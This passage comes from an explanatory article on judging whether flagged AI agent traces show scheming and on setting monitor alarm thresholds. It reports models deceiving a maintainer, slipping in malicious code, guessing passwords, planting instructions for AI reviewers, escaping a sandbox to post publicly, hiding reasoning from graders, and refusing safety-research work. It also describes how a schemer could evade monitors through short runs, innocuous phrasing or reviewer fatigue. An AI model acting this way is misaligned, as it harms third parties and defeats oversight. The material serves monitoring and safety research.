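The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is scheming than if it is not. Suppose that one trace in 100,000 is scheming, and a reviewer finds evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the agent is scheming. The odds of scheming rise from about 1:100,000 to about 1:100, or a probability of about 1%. Further independent evidence with a ratio of 100 raises the odds to about 1:1, or a probability of about 50%.

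Ratios this large are hard to justify. A probability can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 1,000 means the evidence appears in at most one innocent trace in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 innocent traces without finding it once. It's also easy to wrongly assume that pieces of evidence are independent. If an agent deletes a log and then leaves the deletion out of its final report, the omission may add little, because agents that delete logs for innocent reasons may seldom mention it either.

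"Not scheming" covers several explanations, and evidence can rule out some of them without affecting the others. In each of 100,000 hypothetical traces, an agent copied a credentials file while fixing a failing test. The reviewer then learns that in one trace, the agent used a copied key to log in to a service the user had never mentioned. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out prompt injection.

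| Explanation for the copying | Traces | Chance of the extra login | Traces with the extra login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the set-up guide | 89,999 | 0.1% | 90 |
| Misread instruction | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |
| Overeager shortcut | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Scheming | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The login raises the probability of scheming from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,300, but only because it makes the set-up guide and the misreading less likely as explanations. Overeagerness is still 4,000 times more likely than scheming, as it was before the login, because each leads to the login half the time. Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't change their relative probability, however alarming it looks. Much of what OpenAI and Transluce found, such as encoded commands and disabled checks, has this weakness.

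### Testing the explanations for one alarm

The easiest test is to read the whole trace, and related traces from the same project, for actions that would make no sense if the agent had a hidden plan. The SEC cleared the largest United Airlines trades similarly, by looking at what else the buyers owned. An agent collecting keys for later use probably wouldn't advise the user to replace them, since that would make its copies useless. Telling the user about the copy is weaker evidence of innocence, because a schemer that expected someone to notice would lose little by admitting it. Related traces can also count against the agent, for example if a later run of the same model went straight to the copied file without needing it.

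The reviewer can also rerun the case with one feature changed, restarting the agent just before it copied the file. They might run the unchanged case 50 times to learn how often the agent makes the copy, then run each altered version 50 times.

Investigators can alter the reruns to remove the obstacle, by making the test pass without a login. If the agent copied the file in 40 of the 50 original reruns but only 2 of the altered ones, it was probably trying to get past the login. They can also change the goal, for instance by asking the agent to correct spelling in the project's documentation. If the agent still copied the file, an innocent explanation would be less plausible.

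The reviewer can also vary whether the agent believes it is being watched, by telling it in one version that a security team reads every command and in another that logging is off. An agent that misread its instructions should behave the same way in both, so a difference would be evidence against misreading. It would be less useful for telling scheming from overeagerness, because an overeager agent that knows it is cutting a corner may also behave better when watched.

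A careful schemer could pass all these tests by copying the file only when it had a good excuse. UK AISI acknowledged this limit in its own sabotage tests, noting that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success.

Running other models from the same starting point shows whether the situation explains the behaviour. If most of them copy the file, the cause is probably the task or the project. If only one does, the cause is probably something about that model, which could be a harmless habit.

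It also helps to have someone argue the innocent case, as Transluce did with a second model. This works best if the argument leads to something the reviewer can check. For example, the reviewer can look up whether a guide tells everyone to copy the file, or test whether the agent misread an instruction by rewording it and running the agent again. An explanation that would fit any trace is of little use, whether it is innocent or suspicious.

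The final judge should review a flagged trace without knowing that the monitor flagged it. If an agent was flagged for copying credentials, for example, the judge should not see the monitor's score or loaded descriptions such as "stole the credentials". The trace should also be mixed with unflagged ones in which other agents handled credentials. If the judge finds those equally suspicious, the copying is poor evidence of scheming.

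### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute applied several of these tests to its July 2026 incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first alarm came on July 28, when the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a week later the institute still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

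XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that an outside developer examined the code an agent had submitted and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The trace of these actions ruled out an accident, but the agent might have done the same if it had sincerely believed that everyone involved was a simulated character in the exercise.

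To test that explanation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) went back to the moment before the agent submitted the code and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work. Agents on long tasks periodically write such summaries and continue from them. The edits first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the accounts were long-standing, that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, and that the attack would affect real people.

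They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the replies to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the agent direct questions about the project's maintainer, the person in charge of the code. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 clarifications, it continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

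If the agent had attacked because it was mistaken about who was real, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. The replays are therefore strong evidence against that explanation, at least as a full account. They are weaker evidence about whether the agent had a hidden goal. The fall from 25 attacks to 3 suggests that it wanted to finish the challenge but mostly obeyed an explicit ban, though a schemer that feared discovery might also have obeyed.

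The starting point may have made the agent look more stubborn, since the edited summary still recorded its earlier steps against the maintainer. According to XenoSpectrum, the October findings showed that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the answer that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent in the project, although a human programmer who uses that agent would have the same file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the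 year really was 2026. Mythos 5 treated this evidence as decisive, although it was about equally likely whether the maintainer was real or simulated (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A reviewer who already suspects an agent can make the same mistake.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly described the maintainer as simulated. The researchers checked whether new evidence justified this. They gave a judge, Claude Opus 5, the agent's commands and their results but withheld the agent's reasoning, which kept the judge from simply adopting its excuses. The judge had to ignore how likely each explanation was beforehand and assess only how much more likely the results would be if the maintainer were part of the exercise. The new evidence counted against the maintainer being part of the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, was neutral in 6 and supported it in 1. Opus 5 is an imperfect judge, however,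 because it had also attacked in some replays.

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
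| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The incident was therefore not a one-off, and models from more than one company behaved this way. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because it mostly stopped when it could not see a workable attack. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

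Anthropic and the institute disagree about why Anthropic's newer models attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum, while the institute says the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Either explanation would account for fewer attacks, so the lower rates don't show which is right. It would be better to compare attack rates in scenarios that the newer models did not recognise as tests.

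### Anthropic's assessment of the same incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examined the other traces and found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that, in the eight runs apart from the main incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six and tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five. Anthropic judged the behavior to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

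Anthropic rated the main incident about as serious as the same model's earlier upload of a malicious package, but thought the agent had strayed somewhat less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first. That order is useful evidence of motive, because an agent determined to finish the challenge would start with permitted methods, while one that wanted to attack outsiders for its own reasons would need them only as cover.

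The institute's instructions for some of the challenges also mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. In 7 of 10 runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway. This shows a willingness to break rules, but it fits overeagerness at least as well as scheming, since the forbidden route led to the assigned goal.

The agreement between the two investigations is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings. The institute has also given the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

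### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Reviewers often read the agent's written reasoning first. Finding a full plan to deceive the user there would be strong evidence of scheming if innocent agents almost never wrote one. Finding no plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. If scheming agents wrote their plans down half the time, finding none would only halve the odds of scheming.

Agents can also do serious harm without writing about it. In the replays of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model. In the 100 simulated challenges, the range was 40% to 99%. A reviewer who treated the absence of such reasoning as a sign of innocence would therefore have excused many attacks.

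An agent's written notes can omit some of its reasoning. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the system grading it, but left this out of its written notes. One episode does not show how often this happens, but it means that notes with no signs of scheming do not rule it out.

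The agent may not have written the text a reviewer reads, because developers sometimes show reviewers a summary of the reasoning written by another model. In replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts contained a refusal to continue with the task, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarising model was refusing, not the agent. A reviewer who did not know this might conclude that the agent had changed its mind about the task.

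When the agent gives a reason for its behavior, researchers can test that reason with a replay. Mythos 5 excused its attacks by saying that the maintainer was simulated. The attacks continued after the researchers supplied clear evidence that the maintainer was real, which suggests that Mythos 5 had some other reason for them. An agent's claim that its surroundings are simulated is also poor evidence that they are. OpenAI has reported that its models seemed to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from real use inside the company.

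When an agent is questioned afterwards, the conclusion that it "knew" what it was doing can depend on the wording of one question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between words and actions. Asking the question in several wordings, many times each, gives a better idea of how far to trust an answer.

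A model's reasoning can also sound like scheming when its aim may be acceptable. For example, a model in training might write about how its actions will affect later versions of itself, in order to protect a goal it believes its developers gave it. A schemer would reason the same way to protect a goal its developers did not want, so a monitor that flagged every mention of training would flag both. One way to tell them apart would be to change what the model is told about its developers' wishes. A model trying to serve those wishes should then protect the new goal, while a model with a goal of its own should keep protecting the old one.

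### The dispute over attributing intent

Some researchers think that people studying scheming have been too quick to infer motives. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as an invented phrase without working out how often a chimp that made many signs would produce a fitting pair by chance.

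The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimp named Nim could use language, but recordings of Nim's sessions showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. A judge who knows that a monitor has called a trace scheming may also be influenced by what they expect to see, which is one reason to hide the monitor's verdict from the judge.

Summerfield and colleagues criticized scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in terms of beliefs and desires that the results did not support. In one anecdote, GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit, claiming to be blind, to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omitted that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing.

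The critics' examples of missing controls are more relevant to a reviewer. In one well-known study of sandbagging, the researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Following instructions explains this behavior as well as a tendency to deceive would, so the result is not evidence of that tendency. In a study of chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which could have been bad ones. But the critics accepted the finding of cheating for one model, o3, which had tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games.

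One proposed control is for tests in which a model resists being shut down after receiving conflicting instructions. Researchers could give the model equally conflicting instructions about a harmless choice, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as much over the desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown test would not be evidence of a desire to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the objection that an anecdote is enough to show what a model can do in the worst case. They replied that a single act may be a fluke, as when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, and that only a repeated pattern suggests cheating. The objection is partly right, because one well-documented case can show that a model is capable of something. But it can't show why the model did it, which a reviewer needs to know.

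Another objection was that models improve so fast that findings would be useless by the time researchers had run every control. The critics largely agreed, but thought the field favoured speed too much. They rejected more firmly the argument that researchers should accept any sign of scheming as evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. They said high stakes should not change anyone's assessment of the facts. That is right, but high stakes are still a good reason to investigate an alarm that is probably false.

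Later work meets some of these criticisms. The July incident involved a real maintainer on the real internet, not a contrived story. The agent's instructions included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", which may have encouraged persistence, but they did not suggest deceiving anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the same institute as the critics, then ran hundreds of replays instead of relying on a single striking transcript, varied the evidence step by step and compared models. They mostly wrote about what the models stated and did, not what the models believed.

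In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases, but two of the models often refused to do the work. Refusal can delay research as much as sabotage does, but it is open, so counting it as scheming would have produced the kind of inflated result that critics have complained about.

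The criticism about theory is the hardest to answer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish tasks, whether or not the conclusions were true. They admit their evidence is indirect, because they had little information about how the companies trained the models. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a model, rewarding only one for finishing tasks by forbidden means, and comparing the excuses each gives in the same replays.

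## How to set the threshold

After these tests, a reviewer can usually only estimate the probability that the agent is scheming. Whether to act on that estimate depends on how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false, and how much it could prevent if the alarm were true.

### The cost rule

Write P for the probability that a trace is scheming, given the evidence so far. Let C_F be the cost of responding to a false alarm and C_M the loss from missing a real case. If the response always prevents the loss, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of P × C_M, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_F. Responding is cheaper when P × C_M > (1 − P) × C_F, which rearranges to

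P > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Responding to a true alarm costs something too, so strictly C_M is the loss minus that cost.

Suppose a scheming agent would cause a loss of $50 million. If having someone read a trace costs $50, it is worthwhile when P is above 50 / 50,000,050, or about one in a million. If shutting down the company's agents costs $5 million, a shutdown is worthwhile only when P is above 5 / 55, or about 9%. In the 10-million-trace example, an alarm had about one chance in 1,100 of being true. That is about 900 times the threshold for reading the trace and a hundredth of the threshold for a shutdown, so the company should read the trace and keep its agents running. It might also suspend the agent's access to passwords until someone has read the trace, which is worthwhile when P is above about one in 100,000 if the delay costs $500.

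A monitor needs a separate threshold for each response it can trigger. This matters more as companies move from reading traces afterwards to stopping agents as they work. AiNews reports that OpenAI's long-term plans include blocking actions before they run. A false alarm that blocks an action does more harm than one that prompts someone to read a trace later.

Doctors have used the same rule for decades. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. The threshold also depends on the patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of tuberculosis. For hospital patients with HIV, the choices implied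 that doctors would treat at a 3.4% probability of tuberculosis if the patient was unstable and at about 80% if the patient was stable. An agent with access to a live product is likewise a more urgent case than one in a test environment.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version for machine learning, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. When several responses are available, this is safer than checking whether each one is better than doing nothing. A shutdown might be better than doing nothing but worse than a $50 review followed by a shutdown only if the review finds something.

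The rule needs a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. A suspicion score of 90 out of 100 doesn't mean a 90% chance of scheming. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) advises checking the scores against outcomes before choosing a threshold, but there are no confirmed cases of scheming from ordinary work to check against. A developer can instead test whether the decision changes over a range of base rates. In the example, a $50 review remains worthwhile even if scheming is 100 times rarer than assumed, but a shutdown on a single alarm is worthwhile only if at least one trace in about 9,000 contains scheming.

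The response may also fail. If a review recognises only a share r of real cases, it prevents only that share of the expected loss, and the rule becomes

P > C_F / (C_F + r × C_M).

If r is 10%, the threshold for a $50 review rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. In Shenoy and colleagues' study of sabotaged research, human auditors did little better than guessing, so a low r is realistic for subtle cases.

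### When a second check helps

A company can also gather more evidence before it decides. In the earlier example, a second check with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate reduced the 10,009 alarms to about 8 true and 100 false ones. This gave a precision of 7.5%, just below the 9% needed for a shutdown.

De Rooij and colleagues explain how doctors can tell in advance whether a test could change their decision. A positive result from this second check multiplies the odds of scheming by 90, and a negative one divides them by about 10. A positive result therefore still leaves P under 9% if it starts below about 0.11%, and a negative result still leaves it over 9% if it starts above about 50%. The check can change the shutdown decision only if P starts between those two values.

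The check would also cut the number of traces to review from 10,009 to 108, which at $50 each would reduce the cost from about $500,000 to $5,400. But it would wrongly clear a tenth of the true alarms, or 0.9 scheming traces on average, for an expected loss of $45 million. Each cleared trace would still have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being scheming, well above the threshold for a $50 review. With these costs, a company with enough good reviewers to read every trace should use the second check to decide which to read first. Discarding the cleared traces makes sense if the company can't read them all.

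The 7.5% also depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer defences, models related mistakes with a number ρ, which is how often the second check behaves like the first. In the table, the second check repeats the first one's verdict on a share ρ of the flagged traces and judges the rest independently.

| Share of verdicts copied (ρ) | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
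|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 8.1 | 199 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 1,090 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8.6 | 5,050 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Copying 1% of verdicts nearly halves the precision, because it adds as many false alarms as the second check would make by itself. The better the second check is on its own, the more a little copying lowers precision.

AI models do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences were related. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

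k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. With nine judges and φ at 0.39, that is about 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People often disagree about these sentences, so "wrong" only meant differing from the majority of 100 people. But the panel was worth about two judges on a different task as well, which involved comparing pairs of answers.

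*Agentic Security* therefore recommends a second check that differs from the first in some important way, such as using a model from another developer or reading a different kind of evidence. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a system that does this. A scanner flags possible flaws in a website, and the system then resends each suspicious request and gives a language model the site's response. For an agent that copied a credentials file, the equivalent would be to look up the project's set-up guide or rerun the trace with the login removed.

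Cheap second checks have worked well for some related problems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a two-day test of security monitoring that started with 422,509 events a day. Simple detectors and rules for combining their signals reduced these to 85 alerts for a language model to read, plus 21 severe signals that bypassed it. Analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The model cost less than one cent per call. However, real cases were roughly 100 times as common as in the scheming example, and having a model read a long agent trace would cost more than having it read a security alert.

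Google DeepMind uses two cut-offs to decide which cases need a second check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained a probe on a model's activations to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's classification if the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. When the language model checked about 8% of cases, the system made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. False alarms carried the most weight. Detecting these users is easier than detecting an agent that hides its aims, because people asking for such help usually say what they want.

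### Choosing the unit and the cut-off

The developer first has to decide whether to measure the false-positive rate per action, per trace or per day of work. The unit should usually match whatever the response to an alarm applies to. If an alarm sends a whole trace to a reviewer, the rate should be per trace, because checking a trace repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely.

Running several monitors also raises the false alarm rate. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless cases, together sent 47% to review. It therefore set one limit for the combined score. *ConfGuard* (2026) also got more false alarms than it aimed for, using a monitor for agents that predict when machines need maintenance. Against a target of 5%, a cut-off chosen from separate time windows produced false alarms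 on an average of 9.8% of windows in one setting. When the cut-off came from whole machine histories, the average was between 2.1% and 3.4%, provided that the monitor was later used on similar machines.

Judging whole traces can also catch misconduct that develops slowly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole traces before restoring access.

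After choosing the unit, the developer can set the cut-off using the most suspicious score in each harmless trace, as Sadhuka and colleagues did with successful runs. With 100,000 harmless traces and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, no more than 100 traces should score above the cut-off.

A small sample can make a cut-off look safer than it is. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score in the sample. If more than 5% of all harmless traces would exceed some cut-off, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones all stay below it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 independent harmless traces are the minimum for 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no more than 5%. In general, for a maximum rate α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it, the minimum is

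log δ / log(1 − α).

Limiting false alarms to a rate of 0.1% takes a sample of at least about 3,000 traces, and limiting them to one in a million takes about 3 million. A cut-off at the top of the sample may miss most real cases. A larger sample would allow a lower cut-off with the same confidence in the false alarm rate.

Nobody can read 3 million traces to confirm they are harmless, so a developer would probably use unread ordinary traffic. That is fairly safe for a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. In the running example, the threshold would be around the 10,000th-highest score, and 10 scheming traces would hardly move it. But a limit of one in a million would put the threshold near the tenth-highest score. If the monitor were good, the 10 scheming traces would have many of the highest scores, and the developer would set the threshold high enough to let them through.

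The number of alarms also has to match how many the reviewers can read. Suppose the 10 million traces are one month's work, and two reviewers can each read 50 traces carefully a day for 20 days. They can read 2,000 of the 10,009 alarms, and a random 2,000 would include about 1.8 of the 9 scheming traces. If an independent second check left 108 alarms, the reviewers could read all of them, including about 8 scheming ones, and have time for a sample of the rest.

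Developers can plan for the workload from alarms without knowing how common scheming is, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless traces. In *StepShield* (2026), a simple rule-based check passed uncertain steps to a language model. When the share of rogue runs rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

A threshold becomes unreliable when the model or its tasks change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating it monthly or quarterly and after any major change, such as a model update. It also recommends writing down in advance how many false alarms and misses the organisation will tolerate. Without such a record, a tired team could keep raising the threshold until the alarms stopped, without anyone having decided to accept the extra misses.

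### Two attempts at a reliable limit

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on an activation probe to raise alarms. Eight things must be fixed in advance:

- what the probe is supposed to predict
- what information a rival monitor could have seen at that moment
- which cases count as the same, so that they can't appear in both training and testing
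- when the probe takes its reading
- the unit on which an alarm counts
- the rival monitor for comparison
- how to set the threshold
- what the monitor and its alarms cost

A probe that ranks new cases well shows only that the model's activations contain useful information. It adds predictive value if it also beats a good monitor that reads the same material as text. To count as a valid alarm policy, it must also keep false alarms on new cases within the limit and catch enough real scheming, with enough test cases to support both claims.

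Gao required a monitor to catch 80% of real cases with the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. None of Gao's four tests met this requirement, and in two of them Gao had already seen earlier results on the same data. The better of those two had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of real cases at that threshold.

Gao fixed the design of the other two tests before collecting the results. One used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent encounters a prompt injection, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the injected instruction. The agent did so in only 38 cases, and Gao had required at least 40, but this shortfall matters less than the other results. A secondary probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 at the 5% threshold. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration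 and test cases had been alike, the chance of that many would have been only about 0.2%.

The other test predicted when an agent would fail at tasks in a customer-management program. It had 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold, but a limit of 10% required 29. The system therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reported this as a failure to set a policy, not as a false-positive rate of zero. The test also had 28 harmless groups of tasks, one fewer than required.

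These results show that a threshold can produce more false alarms than its limit allows on new cases, even when a developer sets it carefully. They don't show that probes are useless, since probes improved detection in the two tests on earlier data. AgentDojo also made the limit harder to meet, because each case covered ten attempts at the same task and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case.

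In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had more success with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. They monitored an agent that operated a desktop computer and looked for ordinary failures, not scheming. The agent fully completed 290 of 361 tasks. In 64 of the 71 failures, it claimed success at the end, so its own reports were a poor warning of failure.

CURA gives each step a risk score S from signs such as the amount of text the agent writes, phrases like "going in circles" and screens that differ from what usually comes next. It then keeps a running total W:

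new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5).

CURA keeps a running total that rises over a run of suspicious steps and falls back towards zero with ordinary ones. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, so the measurement already accounts for repeated looks at the same trace.

Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using successful runs that they had kept out of the monitor's training. They started with a very strict threshold and loosened it step by step. At each step, a statistical test had to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the false-positive rate was above the limit. They kept the last threshold that passed, which gives at least 95% confidence that the false-positive rate for whole runs is within the limit.

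With a limit of 10%, CURA raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. Kumar and colleagues repeated the procedure 200 times, each time testing on successful runs that the procedure had not used. The false-positive rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the repetitions, about as often as the guarantee allows.

The guarantee depends on future successful runs resembling those used for calibration. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the agent that plans its work with a stronger model, the false-positive rate tripled. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures CURA catches. CURA caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result.

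This gap is serious for scheming because an agent could keep its runs short and avoid the telltale phrases. It might also complete its assigned task while pursuing a hidden goal, in which case CURA's calibration would treat the run as a success. The limits in both papers are far too loose for a search through millions of traces, since 5% of 10 million harmless traces is 500,000 false alarms. With more harmless runs, the method could certify a stricter limit, but it would then probably catch fewer real cases.

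### Many false alarms or few

Some people would accept many false alarms because one missed schemer could be catastrophic. The cost rule supports this as long as the response is cheap. Reading all 10,009 alarms costs about $500,000, and recognising even one real case would prevent a $50 million loss. A catastrophe may also be irreversible, whereas a developer can always do fewer reviews if they waste too much time.

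One could argue that people tend to set thresholds too high. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations based on the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment suggest treating patients once the probability of disease reaches about 2% to 3%. Yet most doctors say they would treat only at 20% to 50% or higher. One reason may be that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In one study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. A manager might similarly be more reluctant to halt a colleague's project by mistake than to let a suspicious trace pass. But the doctors may also have considered factors the calculation left out, such as overcrowded clinics.

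Other people want few alarms because alarms don't protect anyone if nobody reads them properly, as Target's ignored warnings suggest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulation treated missing the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and with errors weighted this way, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. Turan then assumed that the reviewer was perfect for the first 25 actions and became less reliable with each one after that. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent.

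An attacker or a scheming agent could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When Turan tried this with a monitor that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a monitor that escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The simulation is a useful illustration but weak evidence about real reviewers, because Turan assumed the rate at which they tire. The best escalation rate of 64% is also a poor guide to ordinary work, since about two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval. Still, the simulation shows that the simple cost rule is incomplete. If reviewers have no spare time, a false alarm costs $50 and may also take the place of a real case in the queue.

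A catastrophic loss also makes the rule too easy to satisfy. If C_M were $50 trillion, a $5 million shutdown would be worthwhile at one chance in 10 million, which is below the base rate in the running example. The company would have to shut down its agents before the monitor had flagged anything. People who favour precision can fairly reply that C_M should be the loss this response would prevent, not the worst thing any scheming agent might do, because the company may have other chances to stop the agent after missing an early step.

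Much of the disagreement is about three quantities: the cost of a review, the harm from a miss, and the share of real cases that reviewers recognise. Suppose one person thinks that a review costs $50, a miss costs $50 million and reviewers recognise 90% of real cases. The rule then gives a threshold of about one in 900,000. Another person thinks that a review costs $5,000 because it interrupts an engineer's work, that later safeguards would limit the loss from a miss to $500,000, and that reviewers recognise 10% of real cases. The threshold is then one in 11. The alarms in the example have a one in 1,100 chance of being real, so the first person would review them and the second would not.

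If a second check makes different mistakes from the first, the two positions are easier to reconcile. The company can set a low threshold for the automated checks, where a false alarm costs cents, and still send people only as many alarms as they can read carefully. If both checks make the same mistakes, the company has to choose between overloading its reviewers and missing more real cases.

A company can measure what its reviews cost, and it can use known cases to test whether two checks tend to fail on the same cases. It has to estimate the harm of a miss, but it can reduce that harm by limiting what its agents can access. If an agent in the running example could do no more than $50,000 of damage, the threshold for a $50 review would rise to about one in 1,000, and an alarm with a one in 1,100 chance of being true would no longer be worth reading on cost alone.

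## How to check that a monitor works

To apply the cost rule, a developer needs the monitor's error rates and the share of real cases that reviewers recognise. Because no scheming has been confirmed in ordinary work, the developer has to estimate all of these indirectly. False alarms are easier to estimate than misses because the developer can read a sample of the alarms. To estimate misses, it can plant known cases and read traces that the monitor did not flag.

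### Reading a sample of the alarms

Suppose the developer in the running example draws 300 of its 10,009 alarms at random, because letting reviewers pick the alarms that interest them would make the sample as unrepresentative as the quick labels in card fraud. If 75 of the 300 involve knowing misbehaviour of any kind, the share among all the alarms is probably between 20% and 30%. The sample is less informative about scheming, because only 9 of the 10,009 alarms involve it. About three times in four, the sample would contain none of those 9, and the developer would learn only that the monitor's precision for scheming is probably below 1%.

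Two people should judge each alarm without seeing each other's verdict. The table gives an invented result.

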